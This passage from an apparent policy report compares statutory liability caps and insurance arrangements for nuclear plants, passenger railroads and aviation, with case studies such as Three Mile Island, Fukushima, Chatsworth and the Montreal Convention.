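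The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity, which do not owe retrospective premiums. For most of them, the NRC sets the required insurance by multiplying $185 by the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts and by a factor between 1 and 2 for the local population, with a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million. A reactor with 200 megawatts of thermal power would need between $37 million and $74 million. The government pays for damage above the required insurance until the total reaches $560 million.

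This exception could become more important as companies build smaller reactors. NuScale's design puts up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plant like this could operate with a single $74 million policy, which would leave the government to cover up to $486 million. A conventional plant of similar total size would contribute to the industry's pool and have a cap of more than $15 billion. Congress also lets a plant with reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each count as a single reactor if they total no more than 1,300 megawatts. Under that rule, the owner of six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after someone else's accident, instead of $995.6 million.

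Taxpayers bear far more of the risk at the Department of Energy's own nuclear sites, which include weapons facilities and laboratories that private contractors run. The department indemnifies these contractors from the first dollar up to their liability cap of $16.6 billion, so it relies on other penalties to keep them careful. It can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, although a nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed its management fees under the contract. Employees who knowingly and willfully break the rules can be prosecuted.

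The Department of Energy (2023) argued that the indemnity supports safe practices, costs the government little and has no adequate substitute. The department has an interest in this conclusion, because it needs contractors for work that few companies would do at their own risk. But the argument has some merit, because the department chose to run these dangerous sites, often for national defense, and a contractor would charge it for the insurance anyway. Neither reason applies to a private company that decides for itself to build something dangerous and keeps the profits.

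In 2024, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 40 years, so the NRC and the Energy Department can offer its protection to new reactors and contractors until the end of 2065. The NRC had wanted only ten more years because it was unsure how the scheme would suit new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). The 2024 law also quadrupled the cover for Energy Department contractors' accidents abroad to $2 billion, as Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) notes. If the act had expired, only future plants would have gone without protection, because a reactor that already has Price-Anderson coverage keeps it for as long as it operates.

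### Three Mile Island

The scheme's largest test came in March 1979, when one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They asked for any unspent money back, and some families returned a total of several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

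Other claims took much longer to resolve. The insurers settled a class action over residents' economic losses, but litigation continued until 2003. They paid about $71 million altogether, all from the site's own insurance. The NRC's draft report attributes $42 million of this to claims and $29 million to expenses.

The reactor owner's direct losses were much larger. Cleaning up the site cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public, and the owner also lost a nearly new reactor. A liability cap does not reduce such losses. The NRC responded by requiring owners to carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion per site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor.

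No American accident has triggered the retrospective premiums. From 1957 to 2018, the insurers' pool received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, including the $71 million for Three Mile Island. This record shows that the site insurance can handle small and medium-sized claims, but it provides little evidence about whether the operators of 95 reactors could pay $15 billion after a catastrophe, or what Congress would do next.

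### Why the Supreme Court upheld the cap

Before Three Mile Island, an environmental group, a labor organisation and people who lived near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the $560 million cap. They argued that it deprived nuclear accident victims of property without due process and treated them worse than victims of other accidents. The trial court agreed, because it thought the cap bore no rational relationship to the damage an accident might cause and would encourage carelessness.

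The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as an economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and found one in Congress's wish for private companies to build nuclear plants. For the same reason, it thought Congress could treat victims of nuclear accidents differently from other victims.

The Court also found that victims received a fair substitute for their right to sue for more. They got an assured fund, a waiver of defenses, and Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out. Without the statute, they would have had an uncertain claim against a utility that might soon have run out of money. The comparison is reasonable, but the Court gave Congress credit for a commitment that did not oblige it to pay any particular amount. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires a substitute when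 Congress limits people's right to sue.

The Court responded to the concern that the cap would encourage carelessness by saying that it did not weaken the licensing process, and that the utility would probably suffer the largest losses in an accident. Three Mile Island seemed to support the point about losses less than a year later. The argument is weaker for an accident like Fukushima, where damage outside the plant also runs to tens of billions of dollars. The utility's own losses can also motivate it to protect its reactor but give it little reason to limit harm to the public once the reactor is beyond saving.

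### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because it saves owners the cost of insuring against damage above it. Economists usually estimate its value per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. If *p* is the annual chance that a reactor has an accident whose damage exceeds the cap, and *E* is the average damage above the cap in such an accident, then the expected value of the protection is

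*S* = *p* × *E*

Nobody can observe either number directly. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred the risk from the premiums insurers charged for the cover they sold, and extrapolated to much larger accidents. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor-year before the 1988 amendments and about $22 million afterwards. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) found an error in the calculation and cut the later figure to $2.3 million, or $237 million a year for the whole industry. The Congressional Budget Office (2008) estimated $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new nuclear plant.

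A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. The subsidy would be worth about $2.80 per megawatt-hour by Dubin and Rothwell's later estimate and 8 cents by the Congressional Budget Office's. Differences in method, changes in the cap and changes in the value of the dollar explain part of this gap. The subsidy is hard to estimate because premiums for the first few hundred million dollars of cover provide very little information about accidents that cost a hundred times as much.

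If an accident above the cap would leave an average of $100 billion uncovered, an annual subsidy of $22 million per reactor implies that each reactor has a 1 in 4,500 chance of such an accident each year. A subsidy of $2.3 million implies a chance of about 1 in 43,000, and $600,000 about 1 in 170,000. The NRC's draft report put the probability of core damage at 5% over ten years. If this refers to the whole American fleet, as it seems to, the probability is about 1 in 19,000 per reactor-year. Most core damage does not lead to a huge release. If one case in ten did, the subsidy would be about $530,000, close to the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $600,000.

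History suggests a higher figure. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on this scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate of 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be $10 million per reactor-year. The rate is probably too pessimistic for American plants, which differ from Chernobyl's reactors in important ways, but two events are too few to establish the true rate. The subsidy therefore looks trivial under the regulator's models but not under the accident record.

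These estimates measure the cost of full insurance. If the alternative to a cap were unlimited liability without full insurance, the cap would save owners less than this cost, because bankruptcy would limit their losses anyway.

### Why the industry inspects itself

American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool, is one of three private bodies that monitor American nuclear plants alongside the NRC. Its engineers inspect the sites it covers and recommend changes, because the pool pays the first $500 million of harm to the public. It also keeps part of the industry's premiums in reserve and refunds money when claims are low, which gives utilities a modest reason to care about one another's safety records.

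Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, meaning that the utilities it insures also own it and bear its losses. It sends its own engineers to look for fire risks and failing equipment, and it can charge a poorly run plant more. The Three Mile Island cleanup cost much more than the claims from the public, so the mutual often has more money at stake in preventing an accident than the liability insurers do.

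The most thorough reviews are done by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Roughly every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, interviews managers, reviews past mistakes and rates the plant. The institute keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the chief executives of other utilities, so a bad rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers. It also raises the utility's premiums, because the mutual takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

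Inspectors from another utility know where to look for problems, and a plant's staff may speak more openly to them than to a regulator who can fine them. Confidentiality encourages this openness, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the institute is too lenient. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had taken years to develop, and neither the NRC's inspectors nor the industry's had caught it.

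The retrospective premium probably isn't the main reason utilities put up with all this. Suppose better inspections at one plant cut its annual chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Another owner with ten reactors, who could owe $1.66 billion in premiums after such an accident, would see its expected premiums fall by only about $17,000 a year. But after seeing what Three Mile Island did to their industry, utilities had reason to fear that a second severe accident could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the government to close plants everywhere.

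American plants have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the early 1980s, and the industry's defenders give the institute much of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules in the same period, and utilities earned more when their reactors kept running. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the improvement came from private inspections, and even harder to isolate the effect of the insurance scheme behind them.

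### The Paris and Vienna conventions

Most other countries with nuclear plants follow one of two treaties. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. Both make the operator strictly liable, require it to hold insurance or other financial security, and send claims to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened. Both channel legal liability, as well as payment, to the operator alone, so victims cannot sue the supplier of a faulty valve.

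The treaties set minimum amounts of liability, and each country may go higher. The revised Paris Convention requires at least €700 million, but Germany and some other members impose unlimited liability on the operator. A country can therefore remove the cap and still protect suppliers and require insurance, although the insurance itself remains limited.

The amounts vary widely by country. A table of national laws from the Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), an intergovernmental body, lists 96 million leva (about €49 million) for Bulgaria, in an entry dating from 2011. Canada requires commercial power plants to cover 1 billion Canadian dollars. Above that, Canada's Parliament can choose to provide public money, much as the US Congress can.

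Canada and the United States belong to a separate treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, under which members contribute to a further fund after an accident. According to the NRC, the fund would add only about $57 million for an American accident, a third of 1% of what Price-Anderson provides. The treaty appeals to American companies mainly because it gives them legal protection when they sell reactors abroad. Congress decided that these suppliers should pay the American contributions to the fund, but in early 2025 the Energy Department was still working out how to divide the cost among them.

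### Who paid after Fukushima

Japan puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. When the 2011 earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) was therefore liable for all the nuclear damage. But the law required it to have only ¥120 billion of financial security for the site, about $1.5 billion at the time. Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government had agreed to provide that amount itself in return for a fee, and it made the first payment toward TEPCO's liability.

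TEPCO could not have paid the rest and survived, so Japan's parliament created a public corporation in 2011 to keep it solvent. The government gave the corporation bonds to cash for compensation, and TEPCO has used this money to pay victims more than ¥10 trillion. In 2012, the government bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares and took control of the company.

TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities are repaying the compensation money over several decades, while taxpayers cover the interest. The utilities recover much of their share from customers. Since 2020, the government has also collected some of the money through charges for using the power grid, which customers of companies that never owned a reactor also pay. Japan in effect imposed retrospective premiums after the accident, whereas American utilities know in advance how much they might owe for another company's accident.

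Japanese victims received far more than they would have under a cap of ¥120 billion with nothing above it. Unlimited liability helped by giving them a legal claim to full compensation and making it difficult for the government to let TEPCO stop paying. But they received the money only because the government chose to rescue the company. The NRC's draft report estimates the total damage, including the cleanup, at more than $200 billion, which no utility could have paid on its own.

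### India's dispute over suppliers

India's 2010 liability act capped the operator's liability at ₹15 billion and made the government responsible for damage above that, up to an overall limit. Unusually, it also let an operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident. Indian legislators were reluctant to exempt foreign suppliers from liability because they remembered the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which gas from a plant majority-owned by an American company killed thousands. American reactor makers refused to sell on these terms, and a plan to build their reactors in India made little progress.

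In December 2025, India's parliament replaced the act. The new law caps the operator's liability according to the reactor's size, with a maximum of ₹30 billion (roughly $330 million) for the largest. The government still covers damage above that cap, up to an overall limit. The operator can now recover money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from someone who intended to cause the damage. A foreign company can therefore refuse such a term when it sells India a reactor, and if the reactor is defective, the operator, the Indian government and the victims bear the loss.

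## How passenger rail combines a cap with no-fault indemnities

American passenger railroads also have a statutory cap, but it limits only what passengers can recover, and no industry fund pays for losses above it. The railroads decide by contract which of them pays claims up to the cap, so a railroad that causes an accident often pays for very little of the damage.

### The cap on passengers' claims

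In 1997, Congress capped awards for passengers' deaths, injuries and lost property at $200 million per accident (49 U.S.C. § 28103). All the passengers share this amount, however many railroads they sue. The cap includes punitive damages, which passengers can win only with clear and convincing evidence of "conscious, flagrant indifference" to the rights or safety of others. A reckless railroad therefore has the same maximum liability to its passengers as one that made an honest mistake.

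The cap stayed at $200 million for 18 years while prices rose by almost half. In 2015, Congress adjusted it for inflation and ordered a further adjustment every five years. The U.S. Department of Transportation raised it from about $294 million to $323 million in 2021 and to $401.9 million in 2026. The 2026 notice appeared in the Federal Register on 5 August and took effect on 4 September, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. The new cap is worth roughly what $200 million was worth in 1997.

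The same section requires Amtrak, the national intercity railroad, to have at least $200 million of insurance or self-insurance per accident. Congress indexed the cap but not this requirement, so Amtrak could now owe its passengers twice as much as it must insure. The statute mentions only Amtrak, although Smart Cities Dive reports that every passenger railroad must insure up to the cap. Aon's *Commuter Rail Liability Cap Increase*, an insurance broker's briefing, confirms that commuter lines have no such federal duty. They buy this insurance largely because the freight railroads that own much of the track require it.

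### Claims outside the cap

The cap does not limit claims by people outside the train. *Commuter Rail* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a commuter train hitting a freight train and releasing hazardous chemicals. The neighbours' claims would be unlimited, while the passengers would have to share a fixed sum. The cap also does not cover rail workers' claims, because the statute leaves their rights under separate injury laws unchanged. PBS reported that the first lawsuit after the 2015 Philadelphia derailment came from an Amtrak employee, whose claim was not capped.

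The statute is less clear about manufacturers. It caps awards against "all defendants", but it defines a claim as one against a railroad, a state, or their staff, agents and certain affiliates. A passenger might therefore argue that the cap doesn't cover a lawsuit against the maker of a faulty signal. Freight railroads have a stronger case for protection because the statute covers passengers' claims against "any rail carrier", although *Rail Passenger Liability Insurance and Indemnification Reform* (2026), a draft by a subcommittee of the federal Passenger Rail Advisory Committee, says the cap does not apply to freight operators.

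Some states have set much lower limits for their own railroads. When GAO surveyed them in 2009, Massachusetts limited claims over its commuter trains to $75 million, the amount of the insurance. Pennsylvania capped most claims against Philadelphia's transit agency at $1 million per incident. North Carolina used the federal figure of $200 million but applied it to passengers' and bystanders' claims combined. The federal cap is a maximum and does not guarantee that passengers can recover that much.

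### How railroads divide the bill

Freight railroads own most American track. Their trains carry a few crew members, but a passenger train can carry hundreds of people who might sue. The railroads argue that they would not face this risk without passenger service, so they should not have to pay for it even when they cause the accident.

Congress gave Amtrak a right to use the freight railroads' tracks in 1970 but left the terms to negotiation. Amtrak wanted each railroad to pay for the accidents it caused, according to a press investigation that the rail union BLET republished. The railroads' trade association refused. Amtrak then negotiated with one company, Burlington Northern, and accepted an indemnity that became the industry's model. Commuter agencies have less bargaining power because they have no general right to use freight tracks.

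GAO reviewed 33 agreements between commuter agencies and freight railroads. Only two divided liability purely by fault, 21 ignored fault, and ten combined the two approaches. A typical no-fault agreement is a reciprocal indemnity, in which each side covers harm to its own people and property, and passengers count as the commuter agency's people. The agency takes on most of the risk under these symmetrical terms because only its train carries passengers. Seven agreements went further and made the agency pay for all harm, including harm to bystanders and to the freight railroad's staff and equipment.

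### A collision caused by the freight railroad

Suppose a freight train runs a stop signal and hits a commuter train. Only the freight railroad is at fault, and the damage comes to $400 million. Its payments depend on the agreement:

| Loss | Amount | Freight railroad pays, no agreement | Freight railroad pays, reciprocal indemnity | Freight railroad pays, agency covers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
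| Passengers | $300 million | $300 million | 0 | 0 |
| Commuter staff and train | $30 million | $30 million | 0 | 0 |
| Freight staff and train | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 0 |
| Neighbours | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million | 0 |
| **Total** | **$400 million** | **$400 million** | **$45 million** | **0** |

The commuter agency pays whatever the freight railroad does not. It pays nothing without an agreement, $355 million with the reciprocal indemnity, and $400 million in the last case. The $355 million figure is based on the agency and the railroad splitting the neighbours' claims equally, as they do under many of the agreements.

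As with any indemnity, the passengers can still sue the freight railroad, and the agency must then pay. If the agency has only $250 million of insurance, the reciprocal indemnity requires it to pay the other $105 million from its own budget, which usually means from taxpayers. If it cannot, the freight railroad is still liable to the victims, so freight railroads ask for proof of insurance as well as a promise to indemnify them. Among the agreements that specified an amount, the required coverage ranged from $75 million to $500 million.

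If the passengers' losses were $600 million instead, the cap would limit their compensation to $401.9 million, whichever railroad paid. They would bear the remaining $198.1 million themselves.

### Why railroads accept these terms

Railroads told GAO that ignoring fault was the easiest way to settle claims. A collision may have several causes, such as worn track, a confusing signal and a tired driver, and investigators may never establish how much each contributed. The National Academies' *Guidebook for Intercity Passenger Rail Service and Development* adds that an indemnity settles in advance who will defend the lawsuits. Otherwise the two railroads might blame each other at trial, which would be expensive for both and could delay payment to the injured.

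The indemnity can also lower the price of track. One freight railroad told GAO that it charged a commuter agency $150 million for a line with its usual liability terms and would have charged $1.3 billion without them. The $1.15 billion difference was almost six times the most that passengers could then have recovered from a single accident. Unless the railroad expected a series of disasters or an enormous chemical spill, it probably meant the higher price more as a refusal than as an estimate of the risk. Still, the agency got a line that it might not otherwise have been able to afford.

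In return, public agencies pay for other companies' mistakes. Amtrak paid more than $186 million over 20 years for accidents that were not its fault, according to another press investigation republished by BLET. Insurance is expensive even in years without an accident. Eleven commuter agencies told GAO they paid between $700,000 and $5 million a year in premiums, up to about 15% of their operating budgets, and one planned service expected to spend more than 20%.

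The indemnity also gives the freight railroad less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose better driver training would cut the annual chance of the $400 million collision by 0.1 percentage points, preventing $400,000 of expected damage a year. Without an agreement, the freight railroad would save all $400,000. It would save only $45,000 under the reciprocal indemnity and nothing if the agency covered everything. The agency would gain most from the training, but it does not employ the freight drivers. It could ask for better training in the contract, though an agency that needs the track may not be able to insist on it.

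Freight officials told GAO that they have strong reasons to run safely regardless of who pays for an accident. They do have such reasons, since a crash can block a main line for days and federal inspectors enforce safety rules. But these reasons existed before the indemnity and do not replace the incentive it removes. Accident rates are unlikely to show whether the indemnity makes railroads less safe, because so few railroads have purely fault-based contracts for comparison.

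Two California agreements handle the problem more carefully. Metrolink in Los Angeles and Caltrain in the San Francisco area each agreed with Union Pacific, a freight railroad, to ignore fault for the first $25 million of liability and divide about the next $100 million by fault. This avoids litigation over small accidents, where legal costs are high compared with the damage, and makes the careless railroad pay more of the damages from a serious accident.

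### When the railroad at fault was reckless

The arrangement is hardest to defend when the protected company has behaved outrageously. In January 1987, three locomotives belonging to Conrail, a freight railroad, ran past stop signals near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak train. The crash killed sixteen people and injured more than 350. The Conrail engineer admitted that the crew had recently smoked marijuana and that someone had deliberately disabled a warning device. He went to prison for manslaughter. Amtrak had promised to cover its passengers' claims "irrespective of any negligence or fault" by Conrail, so the contract seemed to require Amtrak to pay those claims even though Conrail's crew had caused the crash.

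In 1988, a federal trial court refused to enforce the indemnity for gross negligence or worse, partly because enforcing it would weaken the incentive to run trains safely. The decision alarmed the freight railroads before an appeals court vacated it on other grounds. When Congress passed the cap in 1997, it added a sentence that lets passenger railroads "enter into contracts that allocate financial responsibility for claims".

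In *O&G Industries v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2008), a federal appeals court read that sentence broadly. An Amtrak train had killed a construction worker on a bridge project whose employer, O&G, had agreed to indemnify Amtrak. The court enforced the agreement despite a Connecticut law against indemnifying a company for its own negligence. The jury had found that Amtrak was not reckless, so the court did not need to decide whether the agreement would also cover recklessness, but it said O&G would have had to pay even then because Congress had overruled the Conrail decision.

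The Surface Transportation Board, however, which sets the terms when Amtrak and a freight railroad cannot agree, refused in 1998 to make Amtrak cover freight railroads' gross negligence, because the law required it to consider safety. The board was deciding what to impose on Amtrak, while the appeals court was deciding what two companies could agree to. After a runaway freight car hit a commuter train with about 300 people aboard, a Massachusetts court enforced the Boston agency's indemnity for ordinary negligence but not for gross negligence.

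Of the 31 agreements in GAO's review with some no-fault terms, nine excluded serious misconduct, ten explicitly covered it, and 12 did not address it. Under one, the railroads would indemnify each other even if a driver had been using alcohol or drugs. Freight railroads want serious misconduct covered because they fear that juries now treat ordinary mistakes as gross negligence. One freight railroad told GAO that it would not consider a new commuter service without this coverage.

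Excluding gross negligence from an indemnity may also achieve less than it seems to. Maryland's commuter agency had agreed to indemnify Amtrak except for gross negligence, and arbitrators found that an Amtrak engineer had been grossly negligent in a collision. The agency therefore did not have to indemnify Amtrak, but a second panel held that it still had to provide the insurance it had promised, which in effect covered the conduct excluded from the indemnity. A federal court agreed in 2005.

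### Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink train ran a stop signal near Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a Union Pacific freight train. The crash killed 25 people and injured more than 100. Investigators blamed the Metrolink engineer, who had been sending text messages. He worked for Connex, a contractor owned by the French company Veolia.

Metrolink and Connex created a fund of $200 million, the full amount of the cap, and asked a federal court to settle all the passengers' claims from it. They called this "a genuine limited-fund situation" in their filing, which Courthouse News quotes. Wu's (2011) final judgment in *Southern California Regional Rail Authority et al v. Leticia Magdaleno et al* left Peter Lichtman, a state judge in Los Angeles, to divide the money.

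Lichtman spent three months hearing from 122 claimants, whose lawyers asked for between $320 million and $350 million. He thought separate trials might have produced verdicts at least close to that (Insurance Journal, 2011). His tentative awards came to $264 million (Los Angeles Times, *Compensation determined for Metrolink crash victims*), so he had to cut them by about a quarter. The final awards ranged from $12,000 for a passenger with only psychological injuries to $9 million for a student who had lost part of her brain. Families who lost a breadwinner received $4.2 million on average, and parents who lost children received $1.2 million.

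Some victims received much less than their financial losses. A former law student whose brain injury probably ended her career received $400,000 for economic losses of $2.5 million, according to her lawyer in KPCC's *Chatsworth crash survivors, victims learn their share of $200 million settlement*. The brother of a 19-year-old victim complained that the cap made each life worth less when more people died.

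California's members of Congress asked Veolia to pay more voluntarily, but it had not responded when Lichtman entered his judgment. Veolia was one of the largest utility companies in the world and could have afforded another $64 million. Without the cap, victims could have tried to collect that money from Veolia, although the law might not have made a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

### Philadelphia

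Congress was more generous after the next accident to test the cap. On 12 May 2015, an Amtrak train carrying 245 passengers derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight of them, after taking a curve at more than 100 miles per hour when the limit was 50. Amtrak accepted liability for compensatory damages (Davis, 2017, *In re Amtrak Train Derailment in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania on May 12, 2015*).

That December, Congress retroactively raised the cap to $295 million for the Philadelphia victims. The Hill's *Highway bill raises cap on Amtrak lawsuits for May crash* notes that the retroactive change applied only to them, so the Chatsworth victims got nothing. Amtrak settled more than 125 lawsuits in October 2016 for $265 million, according to WHYY's *Amtrak settles deadly Philadelphia derailment for $265 million*. That was $65 million more than the old cap would have allowed. The new cap may still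 have held the settlement down, because the victims' lawyers could not threaten to win more than $295 million at trial.

The increase shows that a cap gives a company less certainty than it seems to, since Congress can raise the cap after a disaster makes it look unfair. Amtrak was poorly placed to resist, though, because it depends on public subsidies and the government controls it. A private company would have had more reason to challenge a retroactive increase in court.

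### The price of a higher cap

Commuter agencies have complained about the 2026 cap increase because they need more insurance to match it. The Passenger Rail Advisory Committee draft says arranging new cover often takes four to six months, but the higher cap took effect in 30 days. The initial cost was $790,000 for Caltrain and $600,000 for Metrolink, according to Commuter Rail Coalition figures in Smart Cities Dive. A U.S. House bill, the *Passenger Rail Liability Adjustment Act of 2025*, would have postponed the change, but it was still in committee in August 2026.

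If Caltrain's $790,000 bought only the extra $79 million of cover for one year, its insurers would break even with one crash a century that used all of it. More than 20 agencies have run commuter trains for most of the time since 1997, and only the Chatsworth crash clearly comes close to that cost in today's money. This suggests a chance closer to one in 500 a year for a typical agency, although a single crash is weak evidence and a busy line like Caltrain may be riskier than most. Insurers seem to charge several times the expected loss for cover against rare disasters, as the economic argument for caps assumes.

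The advisory draft proposes returning the cap to $200 million or ending its automatic increases. It also suggests studying a national insurance pool and a government backstop for losses above the cap. The full committee had not adopted these ideas when the subcommittee wrote the draft in March 2026. The Philadelphia settlement would be worth about $360 million today, so under a $200 million cap similar victims would receive about $160 million less unless a backstop covered the difference.

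### Canada after Lac-Mégantic

The American cap would not have applied to the worst recent rail disaster in North America, because the people who died were not passengers. On 6 July 2013, an unattended train carrying crude oil rolled downhill into the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, derailed and exploded. It killed 47 people and destroyed much of the town centre. The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic Railway had only C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy a month later.

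Most of the compensation came from about 25 other businesses connected with the oil, the tank cars or the railway, which contributed roughly C$450 million to a settlement in return for protection from further lawsuits. Canadian Pacific, which had carried the oil part of the way, refused to join, and a Quebec judge ruled in 2022 that it was not liable. The victims were fortunate that so many solvent companies had a reason to settle. If the oil had belonged to one small firm, the victims might have recovered little more than the railway's insurance. Even with the settlement, the Canadian and Quebec governments had to pay for much of the cleanup and rebuilding.

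Canada's 2015 Safe and Accountable Rail Act requires federally regulated freight railways to carry between C$25 million and C$1 billion of liability insurance, depending on how much dangerous material they move. If an accident involves crude oil, the railway is strictly liable up to the amount of insurance it must carry. Its liability stops there unless it caused the accident intentionally or recklessly, an exception the American passenger cap lacks.

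A fund pays for damage above that limit. Companies that ship crude oil by rail pay into it before any accident, at a rate that began at C$1.65 per tonne and rises with inflation, until the fund reaches its target of C$250 million. If an accident costs more than the fund holds, the government can lend it the difference and recover the money through later levies. Once the fund was full, about C$500 million would be available to cover claims against a railway required to carry C$250 million of insurance, slightly more than the Lac-Mégantic settlement. Victims would not have to persuade dozens of companies to contribute.

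The levy makes oil shippers pay for some of the danger they create, but it does little to make any one of them more careful. A shipper pays the same amount per tonne regardless of the safety record of the railway it chooses.

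## How aviation and space launch limit liability

International airlines once had a cap on what they owed each passenger, but they gave it up over several decades. On most international flights today, an airline at fault must compensate its passengers in full. American space launch companies have a conditional promise that the government will pay for damage above their insurance, but they have never had a cap on their liability.

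### Why the Warsaw limit failed

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set common rules for injuries to passengers on international flights. Airlines were then small, crashes were frequent, and a few large awards could have ruined a carrier. The treaty limited an airline's liability to 125,000 gold francs per passenger, about $8,300 when the United States joined in 1934. In return, passengers did not have to prove negligence. The airline had to pay unless it proved it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the harm. The limit did not apply if the airline had committed willful misconduct or failed to give the passenger a proper ticket.

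The limit was not especially low at first, since $8,300 in 1934 is worth roughly $200,000 today. But it did not keep up with prices. The treaty defined the franc as a weight of gold, which could have protected passengers from inflation, but governments kept converting it at the official gold price. The limit equalled about 237 ounces of gold, which would have sold for more than $140,000 in 1980 but was worth only $10,000 at the last official American price. The Supreme Court accepted the official price in a 1984 case about lost cargo.

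A 1955 protocol doubled the limit, but the United States still considered it too low. In November 1965 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. To keep the country in, airlines agreed by contract to accept liability of up to $75,000 per passenger, whether or not they were at fault, on journeys with a stop in the United States. The government withdrew its notice the following May, just before it was due to take effect.

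Victims' lawyers also found ways around the limit. They sued aircraft manufacturers, which the treaty did not protect. In 1966 they persuaded an appeals court that the limit did not apply to an Alitalia crash because the airline had printed notice of it in type too small to read. They also proved willful misconduct in two of the worst disasters of the 1980s, the shooting down of Korean Air Lines flight 007 by a Soviet fighter after it strayed off course and the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Both cases took years. The low cap had given families a strong reason to litigate over how badly the airline had behaved.

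The airlines eventually dropped the limit themselves, starting with Japanese carriers in 1992. Most large international airlines followed under a 1995 industry agreement. By then they could buy enough insurance to cover the loss of a full plane, so the original reason for the limit no longer applied.

### The two tiers of the Montreal Convention

The Montreal Convention of 1999, which took effect in 2003, made the new arrangement law. An airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a fixed sum, originally 100,000 special drawing rights. A special drawing right is a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that reviews the sum, set it at 151,880 from 28 December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). ICAO's *International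 air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) converts the new figure to about $202,500 at the October 2024 exchange rate.

Above that sum, the airline owes the rest of the passenger's damages, without limit, unless it proves a defense under the treaty. It can show that it was not negligent, as the law firm Deneys notes, or that somebody else was solely to blame. IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells passengers in its standard ticket notice (2024) that there are "no financial limits" for death or bodily injury.

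Suppose a passenger's death costs the family $2 million, and the airline has not committed willful misconduct. The table shows what the airline would owe under each set of rules, in dollars of the time:

| Rules | Airline proves it was careful | Airline cannot prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Convention in 1934 | 0 | $8,300 |
| 1966 agreement, journeys with a US stop | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Montreal Convention today | $202,500 | $2 million |

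The $202,500 limit applies only to a careful airline. Because a careless airline is liable for the full loss, the treaty does not weaken the incentive to prevent crashes the way a true cap would. Families with modest losses can collect without a dispute over fault, and those with larger losses do not have to find out for themselves what caused the crash.

The first tier also rises with inflation. ICAO reviews it every five years, and a change takes effect unless most member states object. The 2024 increase was about 18%, and law firm Clyde & Co's briefing *Montreal Convention Liability Limits* (2024) reports that 140 states are parties to the convention. Under Warsaw, each increase required a new treaty or a new agreement among the airlines.

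### People on the ground

Neither treaty covers people whom a falling aircraft hits. The Rome Convention of 1952 was supposed to do so. It made the aircraft's operator strictly liable for harm on the ground, up to a limit that rose with the aircraft's weight. For a plane above 50 tonnes, the limit was 10.5 million gold francs plus 100 francs for each additional kilogram. A 330-tonne Boeing 747 would therefore have had a limit of

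10.5 million + 280,000 × 100 = 38.5 million francs

When the 747 entered service in 1970, total liability to everyone harmed by a crash was capped at about $2.6 million. Each person killed or injured could recover at most 500,000 francs, or about $33,000.

About 50 countries joined, but the United States, Britain and Germany did not, and Canada and Australia later left. Governments had little reason to accept such low limits for their own residents. International passengers need common rules because they may board in one country and crash in another, while most people hit by a falling plane can sue at home. In 2009 negotiators agreed on two replacement treaties, one of which would create an international fund for victims of terrorist attacks, but neither has enough ratifications to take effect.

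In the United States, people on the ground who are harmed by an aircraft accident rely on state tort law, which has no general cap on damages. Federal rules require a large airline to carry only $20 million of insurance per accident for these claims. Major airlines buy far more, but until 2001 few people had considered how much damage an airliner could do if someone deliberately flew it into a city.

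### What Congress did after September 11

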